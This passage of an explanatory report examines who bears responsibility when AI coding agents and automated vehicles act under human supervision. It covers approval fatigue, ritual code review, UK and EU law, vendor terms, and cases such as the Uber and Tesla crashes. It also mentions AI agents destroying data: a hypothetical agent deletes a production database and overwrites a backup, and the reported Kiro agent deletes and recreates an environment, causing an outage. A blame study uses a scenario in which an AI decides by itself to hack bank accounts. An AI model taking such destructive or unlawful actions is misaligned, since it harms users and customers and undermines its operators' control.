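
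They may have moved from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That could be a sensible use of attention, since they no longer had to stop for every harmless command. But the rise in interruptions doesn't show that they were more vigilant overall. Someone who sees no prompts can't refuse one, so objections that would once have been refusals may now count as interruptions.

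Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic notes that part of the trend may reflect users adjusting that setting to their preferences. The default has since reversed, so a beginner's agent now starts with the kind of freedom that many users once granted only after hundreds of sessions. The beginner may not yet know when to interrupt it.

### When output outgrows review

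Code review should catch some of what users and classifiers miss. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that review stops doing this when agents produce changes faster than people can understand them.

Romanchuk and Bondar compare G, the rate at which decisions need approval, with H, the rate at which a person can properly verify them. Suppose a reviewer has two hours a day and needs 20 minutes to understand a typical change, so H is six a day. If agents help colleagues produce 12 changes a day, the reviewer has ten minutes for each. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once G rises far enough above H, the reviewer's understanding no longer affects the decision. In what they call "ritual review", the reviewer approves because the automated tests passed, and the record looks the same as if the reviewer had read the code.

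The result is what they call a responsibility vacuum, in which nobody has both the authority to approve a decision and the capacity to understand it. It resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's case of the programmers and commanders, but here the cause is simply the amount of work. More automated tests could make this worse, since a busy reviewer may rely on the results and spend less time reading the code.

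Romanchuk and Bondar think a company has to choose between limiting the number of changes, making somebody responsible for whole batches or systems, and letting the software deploy changes while the organisation accepts the liability. Better tools or training can only postpone the choice.

The argument is theoretical, and it is probably too strict. Reviewers can divide their time unequally, spending two minutes on a corrected spelling and an hour on the payment code. Romanchuk and Bondar say that their conclusion doesn't depend on exactly when reviewers stop understanding the changes, but a company would need to know whether it had reached that point. And even if a reviewer couldn't understand a change, a manager who doubled the workload without adding reviewers may have known this would happen, and could then be responsible.

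*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The total number of pull requests had roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

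Human review became less common and less detailed. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month while approving roughly twice as many changes without comment. This is consistent with people having a fixed capacity for careful review and approving the rest.

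Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) didn't rise. If human review had been catching many serious mistakes, and nothing had replaced it, one might expect more reverts. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the mistakes, the agents made few, or the human reviews had never caught much.

Reverts are a crude measure, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A team may fix a bug without reverting the change that caused it, and code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years. The results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show whether anyone understood the changes, because a change can work without anyone knowing why.

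The evidence of ritual is also mixed. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read everything and found nothing wrong. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments than others, after adjusting for author, month and size. By the end, nearly a third of all pull requests had no human review, so the company had partly abandoned the ritual. Those changes may have no reviewer's approval to interpret.

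He and colleagues studied one enthusiastic company with unlimited AI budgets, but there are similar signs elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and 46% on the rest. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 reviewers, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

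Romanchuk and Bondar therefore seem right that review becomes less thorough when output grows faster than the number of reviewers. It is still uncertain whether review becomes an empty ritual and how much harm that does.

### What an approval shows about responsibility

An approval is good evidence that someone allowed an action, but much weaker evidence that they judged it safe. If people approved dangerous commands at the rate the paid testers did, about nine in ten would get through. A company that relies on such approvals as its main protection could know that they will usually fail to stop a dangerous command.

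This affects how much blame Dana deserves for approving the deletion in four seconds. Even if the prompt named the production database, most people might have done the same on their sixtieth prompt of the day. She still deserves some blame because she could have slowed down, but this makes her employer and the tool's designers more responsible for a process in which one predictable lapse could destroy the data.

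An approval should count for more when the person had time, could see the likely effects and could have stopped the action by refusing. Approval of a plan often meets these conditions better than approval of the fortieth command. But it would be unfair to treat approval of a plan as approval of a step the plan didn't mention. When approving the plan also changed the agent's mode, the user accepted that change only if they knew about it.

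A person can also accept responsibility without understanding every detail. A manager who signs off a release may be promising to answer for it, whoever wrote the code, and a team can give code reviewers the same role. But they have to know that approving the work means accepting responsibility for it. A user who clicks "yes" on a permission prompt is allowing a command to run, and hasn't obviously promised to answer for the rest of the session.

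When the classifier approves an action, nobody accepts responsibility at that moment, so responsibility has to rest on earlier choices, including the user's choice to work in automatic mode, the employer's choice to permit it and Anthropic's choices about what to block. The user's share is harder to justify if the session started in automatic mode by default, regardless of who bears the loss under the vendor's terms.

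## How laws and contracts assign responsibility in advance

After the data loss, Dana, her employer and the vendor could argue about whose earlier choice mattered most. Laws and contracts can settle much of that argument before anyone starts work. Some keep one person responsible throughout, while others transfer responsibility along with control, require an organisation to prepare someone to supervise, or make the customer responsible for the outcome. They can assign responsibility very differently for the few minutes around a handover.

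### Keeping the driver responsible

The simplest rule keeps the same person responsible whatever the machine does. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations commission that develops international vehicle rules, applies this rule to driver assistance systems that handle steering and speed under the driver's supervision (SAE Level 2). UNECE reasons that these systems assist drivers but never replace them, so "there is no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle". This holds even if the car starts a manoeuvre by itself.

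The regulation governs how manufacturers get vehicles approved and places no requirements on drivers, whose duties come from national law. But its approach still depends on drivers. For instance, UNECE accepts that a system may not follow every country's traffic rules, and relies on the driver's involvement to compensate.

UNECE also recognises that drivers are likely to supervise less as a system gets better, because they come to trust it. Manufacturers must therefore ensure that the car gives drivers enough information to supervise the system, checks that their hands are on the wheel or their eyes on the road, and warns them if they seem disengaged. If a driver ignores the warnings, the car must stop. These checks detect only physical signs, and UNECE acknowledges that current systems can't directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged.

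Under this rule, Dana is responsible for everything the agent does in the database example until 14:50, and Lee is responsible afterwards. The silent return to automatic mode at 14:42 makes no difference, because no mode would have relieved Dana of her duty. Neither of them needs to know the mode to know who is responsible, which is an advantage. But they do need to know it to supervise well, and Lee would be responsible for the lost backup even though Lee had been in charge for only five minutes and nobody had mentioned the agent's mode.

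Dana's tool also lacks the protections that come with the driver's duty. Nothing in the example checks whether she is watching between 14:10 and 14:41 or stops the agent if she isn't. A company that applied the rule for drivers without the rules for manufacturers would expect more of its engineers than UNECE expects of drivers.

### Moving responsibility along with control

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes a person the "user-in-charge" of a vehicle when an authorised self-driving feature is on and they are in the vehicle, in a position to control it, but not controlling it. With some exceptions, that person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. If the car runs a red light while the user-in-charge is watching a film on the built-in screen, they commit no offence by running the light.

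This immunity doesn't seem to be in force yet, so for now the Act is more useful as a detailed design than as a protection for drivers. The government is bringing the Act into force in stages. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) describes the permit scheme for automated passenger services, in force since May 2026, as among the first significant operational parts to take effect. In late July, much of the rest still depended on further regulations, and the government had not formally responded to the evidence it collected on how the main provisions should work, including those on the user-in-charge. According to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the Future of Automated Vehicles*, the government aims to implement the whole Act by 2027.

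In that design, responsibility for the driving passes to a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", which must ensure that the vehicle drives safely and legally throughout its life. The kind of responsibility also changes. A driver who runs a red light can be prosecuted, whereas a company whose vehicle does so may be fined, ordered to put things right or stripped of its authorisation. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) adds that prosecutors could charge a company that misled regulators about safety.

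The user-in-charge keeps the duties that have little to do with steering. They must have a licence, be sober enough to drive, and stay awake in the driving seat. They are also responsible for unpaid tolls, and for a badly parked vehicle if they choose to leave it there.

Someone who climbs into the back seat still has these duties, because the Act treats them as the user-in-charge until another person takes over or the self-driving feature turns off. Companies could usefully apply this rule to engineers' shifts, since it prevents one person from leaving a role before someone else has taken it over.

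Some vehicles will have no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must oversee the journey and respond to problems. This arrangement may be a better model for coding agents that run overnight unattended.

### Before and after a transition demand

Under section 7 of the Act, *Transition demands* (2024), a demand that the user take over starts a "transition period". The government must set requirements designed to make that period long enough for the user to prepare and then take control. The vehicle must keep driving safely and legally during it, and signal again when it ends. The Act sets no minimum length, and the Department for Transport has asked whether to adopt a minimum like the ten seconds in the UN rules on lane-keeping.

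The user's legal position depends on when they take over:

| Situation | Can the user be guilty of a driving offence? |
|---|---|
| The vehicle is driving itself | No |
| The period is running and the user has not taken over | No |
| The user takes over before the period ends | Yes, as a driver, but with some protection for consequences of what the vehicle did earlier |
| The period ends and the user has not taken over | Yes, unless the offence results from the vehicle failing to deal safely with the lack of response |

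The protection for a driver who has just taken over covers a case that simpler rules miss. If a car gets much too close to a lorry and the driver takes the wheel a second before the collision, the driver keeps the immunity unless the collision also results from driving that fell below what one could reasonably expect of "a careful and competent driver in the circumstances". Those circumstances presumably include having only one second to react.

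A driver who takes over after three seconds and swerves into a motorcycle they didn't look for is in a worse position, because the mistake is their own. If they had waited, they would still have had immunity. The Act therefore gives users a reason to use the whole period to prepare, which seems sensible given how long drivers take to check their mirrors.

When the period ends, a person can become answerable for a vehicle they are still not controlling. The justification is that they agreed to be available and had fair warning. A prosecutor would still have to establish an offence after the user loses the immunity, because the Act specifies that the user is not treated as having caused vehicle behaviour that they didn't in fact cause.

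A user could lose the immunity because they can't show what happened during a few seconds. Someone who claims it must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, normally, that they were not past the end of a valid transition period. If they argue instead that the vehicle failed to deal safely with their lack of response, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

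A similar rule for coding agents would assign responsibility differently in the database example. From 14:10 the vendor, or some other authorised company, would answer for what the agent did in automatic mode. The prompt at 14:41 would resemble a transition demand, except that Dana couldn't run out of time, because the agent waits until she responds. When she approved the deletion, she would take control and become responsible for that decision. She might have a defence if the agent chose the wrong table and a careful and competent engineer, shown the same prompt, would also have approved the deletion. When automatic mode resumed, the vendor would again be responsible for the agent's actions, so neither Dana nor Lee would answer for the overwritten backup.

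Under the Act, if the government withdraws or alters a vehicle's authorisation and the user could not reasonably be expected to know, the user keeps the legal position they had before. A similar rule could help Dana, who relied on a mode that had changed without her knowledge.

Vendors are unlikely to accept this arrangement today. The British immunity applies only to a vehicle that can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, in specified places and conditions. Traffic law defines fairly clearly what is legal, but whether an agent should delete a table depends mostly on what its user wanted, which Anthropic's classifier has sometimes misjudged.

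### Requiring an organisation to prepare a supervisor

The European Union's AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), focuses more on what organisations do beforehand. Some of its articles on "high-risk" AI systems are relevant to handovers. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and stop it.

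Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Their other duties include monitoring the system, keeping logs for at least six months and telling affected workers that it is in use (European Commission, *Article 26*).

None of these three articles applies yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in a list of sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into certain regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

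They probably won't apply to most coding agents even then. Farrag and Saber find nothing in the Act's classification that makes these tools high-risk. The sensitive areas include critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, and the law firm Gowling WLG notes that a system's classification depends heavily on its intended purpose. An agent sold for general programming would therefore probably fall outside the rules, but they could cover one sold as a safety component for running a power grid.

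According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, although the EU AI Act requires human involvement in high-risk systems. A vendor therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk category just by adding an approval button. This is a sensible precaution, because otherwise the cheapest way to comply might be to pay someone to approve everything.

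Singapore has a voluntary framework written specifically for agentic AI, so the question of whether a coding agent is high-risk doesn't arise in the same way. Farrag and Saber say the framework makes human accountability one of four pillars of governance and adapts the usual human approval process to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They note that it assigns accountability to roles in an organisation, as other governance frameworks do, whereas their study looks at individual events such as an approval or a merge.

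Suppose Dana's company had followed the European rules voluntarily. It would have trained both engineers, given each of them authority to stop the agent, and kept the logs. It could still have had no rule for telling Lee which mode the agent was in at 14:50. Article 26 would have made sure that a competent person was available to supervise, but it wouldn't have determined which of the two engineers was supervising at a particular minute.

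The rules would improve the investigation, though, because an investigator would have to look at what the company gave Lee as well as what Lee did in those five minutes. If Lee had never been trained on the tool, the company would have failed in its duty before Lee sat down. This approach is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires that someone was in a position to understand the system. An employer with a duty to train its staff can't easily defend itself by saying they didn't understand the tool.

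### Leaving the outcome with the user

These laws are either not yet in force or not about coding agents, so a contract is the document most likely to apply to Dana's lost data. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers read them independently and classified the clauses on ownership, liability, data and automated use.

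AI vendors generally give users rights over the tool's output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. OpenAI's terms, for example, give users ownership of the output but require them to evaluate its accuracy, with human review where appropriate. GitHub makes users fully responsible for Copilot's suggestions.

The terms differ more in how much of a loss the user might have to bear. Anthropic's consumer terms limit the company's total liability to the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater. A lost production database could cost thousands of times as much. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains go further and require users to indemnify them, or cover the vendor's own losses, for certain claims. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims about output, but withdraws it if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features, so an employee's choice of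 settings could affect what the employer can recover.

Treude mainly criticizes these documents for treating delegation to an agent like using a tool. Users bear the same responsibility whether they accepted one suggested line or left an agent to make hundreds of changes. Some of the terms do anticipate agents, such as Anthropic's, which cover "actions", including the manipulation of software, but these too are at the user's own risk. Treude thinks this allocation makes sense when a person supervises closely, but becomes harder to justify as agents do more by themselves.

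Under such terms, the vendor holds the customer responsible for the outcome at every point in the database example. If the account belongs to Dana's employer, the customer is probably the company, and Dana and Lee are members of its staff. The handover between them at 14:50 does not change who is responsible under the contract. The switch to automatic mode does not change it either, unless a clause like OpenAI's applies.

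So the contract may settle who pays for the database but not which engineer should have been watching the agent. It also can't take away the rights of people who didn't sign it, such as shoppers whose orders have disappeared, and the general law may override some of its limits. Treude's sample includes both consumer and business terms, and a large company may have negotiated better ones.

The terms call for users to check the agent's work, but the products rarely remind them to do so. Treude notes that developers may encounter the terms only when they create an account. Someone like Lee, who takes over a colleague's session, may never have seen them.

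### Certainty and duties nobody can perform

Under a fixed rule, everyone knows beforehand who will bear a loss, so they can buy insurance or decide that the tool isn't worth the risk. Nobody can escape responsibility by arguing about which mode the machine was in, and the person who will have to answer for the result has an incentive to supervise.

However, responsibility can be certain even when it passes from one party to another. In a *Written statement to Parliament* (2025), the British government says its Act sets out "clear legal responsibilities", even though responsibility under the Act moves between the user and a company. That description seems fair, because the end of a timed period is a clear boundary if both sides can establish when it occurred, though a mode change that the user never notices is a very poor one.

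The argument about incentives depends on what the responsible person can do. Suppose one command in every 1,000 would cause $50,000 of damage, an average of $50 per command. If a minute of careful reading would catch 80% of the dangerous commands, it would save $40 on average, much more than a minute of an engineer's time costs. Making Dana or her employer bear the loss gives them a good reason to insist on careful reading. But if the prompt doesn't show which database the command affects, reading it may catch none of the dangerous commands. It would then save nothing, even if the possible loss were $5 million. The vendor could fix this by displaying the database's name, but has less reason to if the customer always pays for the damage.

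A defender of the fixed rule can reply that people make useful choices before they reach the prompt. Dana could have kept a backup out of the agent's reach at 14:00, or refused to use automatic mode on a system with customer data. A duty she couldn't perform in four seconds may have been easy that morning. This is a good reason to hold her or her employer responsible for those earlier choices, but it doesn't show that she should answer for failing to notice something the screen never displayed.

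Fixed rules are easier to defend for liability between companies than for blame between colleagues. A company can reasonably agree to pay for losses it couldn't have prevented, as an insurer does. Disciplining or prosecuting an engineer for the same loss is much harder to justify, because it treats the engineer as at fault.

The reply about earlier choices hardly applies to Lee, who joined at 14:50 and had made none of those choices. A fairer rule would give Lee a short period to find out what the agent was doing and which mode it was in. During that period, either the agent would be paused or Dana would remain responsible. The British Act would give drivers similar protection, but none of the contract clauses Treude reports gives it to an engineer taking over a session.

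## How blame settles on the nearest person

Laws and contracts can settle who pays for a harm, but people start blaming someone as soon as they hear about an accident, often before investigators know what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that this blame tends to fall on the machine's operator, even if the operator had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

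### Elish's argument

Elish starts by observing that automation spreads control of a system among designers, managers, regulators and software, while formal responsibility often stays with the operator. US aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this, even though the autopilot may do most of the flying. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the failure is officially the pilot's alone.

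Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. Later inquiries found that managers had known about clogged filters for weeks without shutting down the reactor, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. The presidential commission also criticised the plant's management and control room, but wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

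Elish's second case is Air France 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected. She accepts that they should have had the knowledge and time to recover. But she objects that American news coverage focused on their confusion and only mentioned late in the story the faulty speed sensors, which Airbus had already started replacing on other aircraft.

A moral crumple zone differs from a scapegoat in how it arises and what it protects. People usually choose a scapegoat, and may choose almost anyone, as when a manager blames a rival department for a failed project. A moral crumple zone can form without anybody intending it, because the system's design puts a person with formal authority at the point where failures become visible. It also protects the machine in particular, since people come to see the technology as sound and the operator as its faulty part.

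Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when the manufacturer had already been found at fault after months of inquiry. The technicians also had no way to know the machine had malfunctioned, and it had clearly failed to work as designed. She therefore expects moral crumple zones to appear mainly right after highly publicised accidents.

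This makes the idea partly testable, but a few chosen cases can't show how often moral crumple zones occur. Elish studies public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. A moral crumple zone involves misplaced blame by definition, so anyone who uses the term must first decide how much blame the operator deserved.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Television channels and websites soon replayed a video of the driver looking down just before the impact. The local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges.

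The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report in 2019. It reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car detects the woman. Its software classifies her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises an imminent collision and starts a one-second delay, which Uber had added to prevent needless braking. |
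| 0.2 seconds | The car sounds an alert and starts to slow down. |
| 0.02 seconds | The driver takes the steering wheel. |

Zhang and colleagues combined takeover studies and found that drivers needed about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a demand to take control. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact therefore came too late for a handover. Volvo, the car's maker, had fitted its own automatic braking, but this was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites an expectation at the time that Volvo's system would have stopped the car before it reached the woman.

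The driver's job, however, was to watch the road without waiting for an alert. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, rarely checking what its safety drivers were doing, and removing the second employee who used to ride in each car.

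Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The case fits Elish's account fairly well, but the driver was not blameless, since she could have prevented the death by doing her job. Uber, however, had paid her to sit alone for hours watching a car in which she rarely had to intervene, and decades of research on automation had given it good reason to expect her attention to fail. Blaming her was reasonable, but prosecuting only her is harder to defend as a measure of who was at fault.

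### Benavides v. Tesla

A later case had a different outcome. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee had to supervise it throughout. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

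McGee had his foot on the accelerator. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but pressing the pedal overrode the limit while the car kept steering, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which summarises the evidence before trial. McGee had therefore taken over the speed but not the rest of the driving. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a visual warning that its cruise control would not brake.

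The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the parked SUV and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with only a visual alert, while McGee was looking at the floor.

In the three months he owned the car before the crash, McGee received 23 "strikeouts" from Autopilot for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla's systems recorded this behaviour, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. McGee accepted that driving safely was his responsibility and that he would have seen the junction if he had looked up. He also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

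In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It assessed the victims' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant.

#### Tesla's defence

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argues that McGee alone caused the crash. It says that he was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a product by what was technically possible when the manufacturer made it. Tesla also says that it gave clear and repeated warnings, and that holding it liable would discourage companies from adding safety features, since a feature that protects many drivers may also embolden a few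 reckless ones.

The victims' lawyers alleged three design defects. They said Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored drivers with a camera, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that the last change could make cars brake for hazards that aren't there and so cause rear-end crashes.

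Tesla's position is strongest on braking, because one of the victims' experts had not concluded that the automatic emergency brakes should have activated. It is weaker on where drivers could use Autopilot, because the software allowed the steering feature on Card Sound Road even though Tesla's manual said it was only for highways and limited-access roads. The 23 strikeouts also make it hard to call this driver's inattention unforeseeable.

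Even so, the victims' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone in any car. He believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle, which suggests that Autopilot affected his decision to reach down for the phone. But nobody can be sure whether he would have done so if he had known that nothing else was steering.

#### The crash data and the appeal

The two sides also fought over the car's recorded data. Tesla says that the court rejected a claim that it had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and that the victims' lawyers still used the subject to suggest a cover-up to the jury. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge later penalised the company, in October 2025, for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Tesla had told the victims' side that some crash data did not exist, but an outside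 researcher retrieved it.

Disputes like this affect who gets blamed, because the evidence against the nearest person often arrives first. McGee told the emergency operator within minutes that he had been looking down, and an investigator needed only a recording of the call to establish that. Finding out what the car had detected required data that the manufacturer was better placed to retrieve and interpret.

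Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment, or at least to cap the punitive damages at about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the appeal as pending, with no entry after 9 July.

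The verdict may do little for drivers, whatever the appeal court decides. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, whereas these victims were bystanders. In most US states, a driver who is 67% at fault can recover nothing, so if McGee had been the person injured, Tesla would usually have owed him nothing under the same division of fault.

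### Experiments on blame

Psychologists can change one detail of a story at a time and measure how blame shifts, whereas a jury considers one accident, with lawyers arguing on both sides.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imagined crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers, each a person or a machine, shared control of the car. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, as was roughly the case in the Uber crash, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers concluded that the public might react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that leaving safety standards to juries could be a mistake.

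Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found a rather different pattern with an AI agent. Participants from the UK and US read about a person and an AI system involved in hacking bank accounts, and rated how much each was to blame on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers varied who gave the instruction and who decided to break the law:

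| What happened | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| Person asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI sets the goal and decides to hack | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, person does it | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, person decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

When a person ordered the hacking, participants blamed the person more than the AI that carried it out, so they did not simply blame whoever was closest to the harm. When the AI chose to break the law by itself, they mostly blamed the AI. But they still held people to a higher standard, since a person who decided to hack got a rating of 94 and an AI that made the same decision got 74.

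Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer had skipped safety tests, and the user had asked for money and left the system unsupervised. Participants saw the developer as a major cause and gave the user significantly lower ratings than when the story had no developer. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Participants did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame, so they could have blamed everyone heavily. The results suggest that a user may get more blame when nobody mentions the developer.

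A third study looked at the person's place in the process. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes two experiments about an AI triage system that wrongly gives a hospital patient low priority, after which the patient dies. In the first, with 260 participants, a nurse had to authorise each decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no part once the system was running. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two arrangements. Their ratings were very different, presumably much lower, when the nurse had no part.

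If this applies to coding agents, an engineer who switches from approving every action to watching and intervening should expect about as much blame as before. That seems hard to justify if the engineer now has much less chance to notice a particular mistake.

The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. This changed how much responsibility participants assigned to the hospital's IT staff and its board, and the researchers conclude that bad design shifts blame up the chain. The effects were fairly small, accounting for about 2% and 3% of the variation in ratings after allowing for other factors. The nurse's rating did not change detectably, so participants did not noticeably excuse the nurse for having to work with a badly designed system.

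These results conflict in places, and so does the earlier research. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than the humans involved. They also cite a healthcare study in which people blamed human and machine about equally, and a farming study in which people blamed a robot less than a person or company that made the same decision.

One possible explanation is that people blame a person more when the story includes a mistake by that person. The user who asked an AI for money had done nothing obviously wrong, whereas the human driver in the shared-control crashes had. The nurse who was supposed to catch errors had at least failed to catch one. This would also fit Elish's cases, since the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France 447 made visible mistakes. But the studies used different scenarios, so this is a guess that someone would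 need to test directly.

None of these experiments reproduces the first days after a real accident. Carro and Lagnado told their participants what each party had done. Someone watching the video from the Uber car could see the driver looking down, but not the software failing to recognise a pedestrian.

### Explaining decisions at work

Most workers who answer for automated decisions will never be involved in a fatal accident. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who regularly used decision-making systems, for about 90 minutes each. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance, and five in management or in jobs where software assigned the work.

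Only the finance workers had to explain decisions made by a system. Their banks used automated underwriting to approve or refuse loans, and the workers told customers the result. One said that customers ask "me", not the system, why they were refused. Another described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused, and could only apologise for not knowing why. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. The managers thought the system had missed this context, but they had few ways to add it or change the result.

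Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain accountable for outcomes the system decides. The doctors in the study were in a better position because they made the final decision they answered for. Several of the management group had formal authority to reject the system's recommendation but good reason not to, because they had to justify rejecting it, while following it needed little explanation. One recruiting director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

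With only 16 people, the study can't show how common any of this is. Each arrangement also came from a different line of work, so some of the differences may be due to banking or medicine rather than the AI. Having to explain a refusal is milder than being blamed for it. A customer may be angry with a loan officer without believing that the officer made the decision. The officer is more at risk of blame if an employer or a court later treats the explanation as proof that the officer controlled the decision.

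Companies can increase this risk while trying to be responsible. Management guidance from September 2026, described in *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026), recommends naming an accountable human for every decision. SmarterArticles warns that this person may be an employee who could not inspect or stop the system. The guidance also recommends holding developers and the company responsible, but that is much harder than writing a name on a form.

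### The disputed Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, was down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The newspaper's sources were unnamed people familiar with the incident.

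Amazon rejected this account in a public statement. It said the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said the interruption was extremely limited and that no customers had contacted it about the problem.

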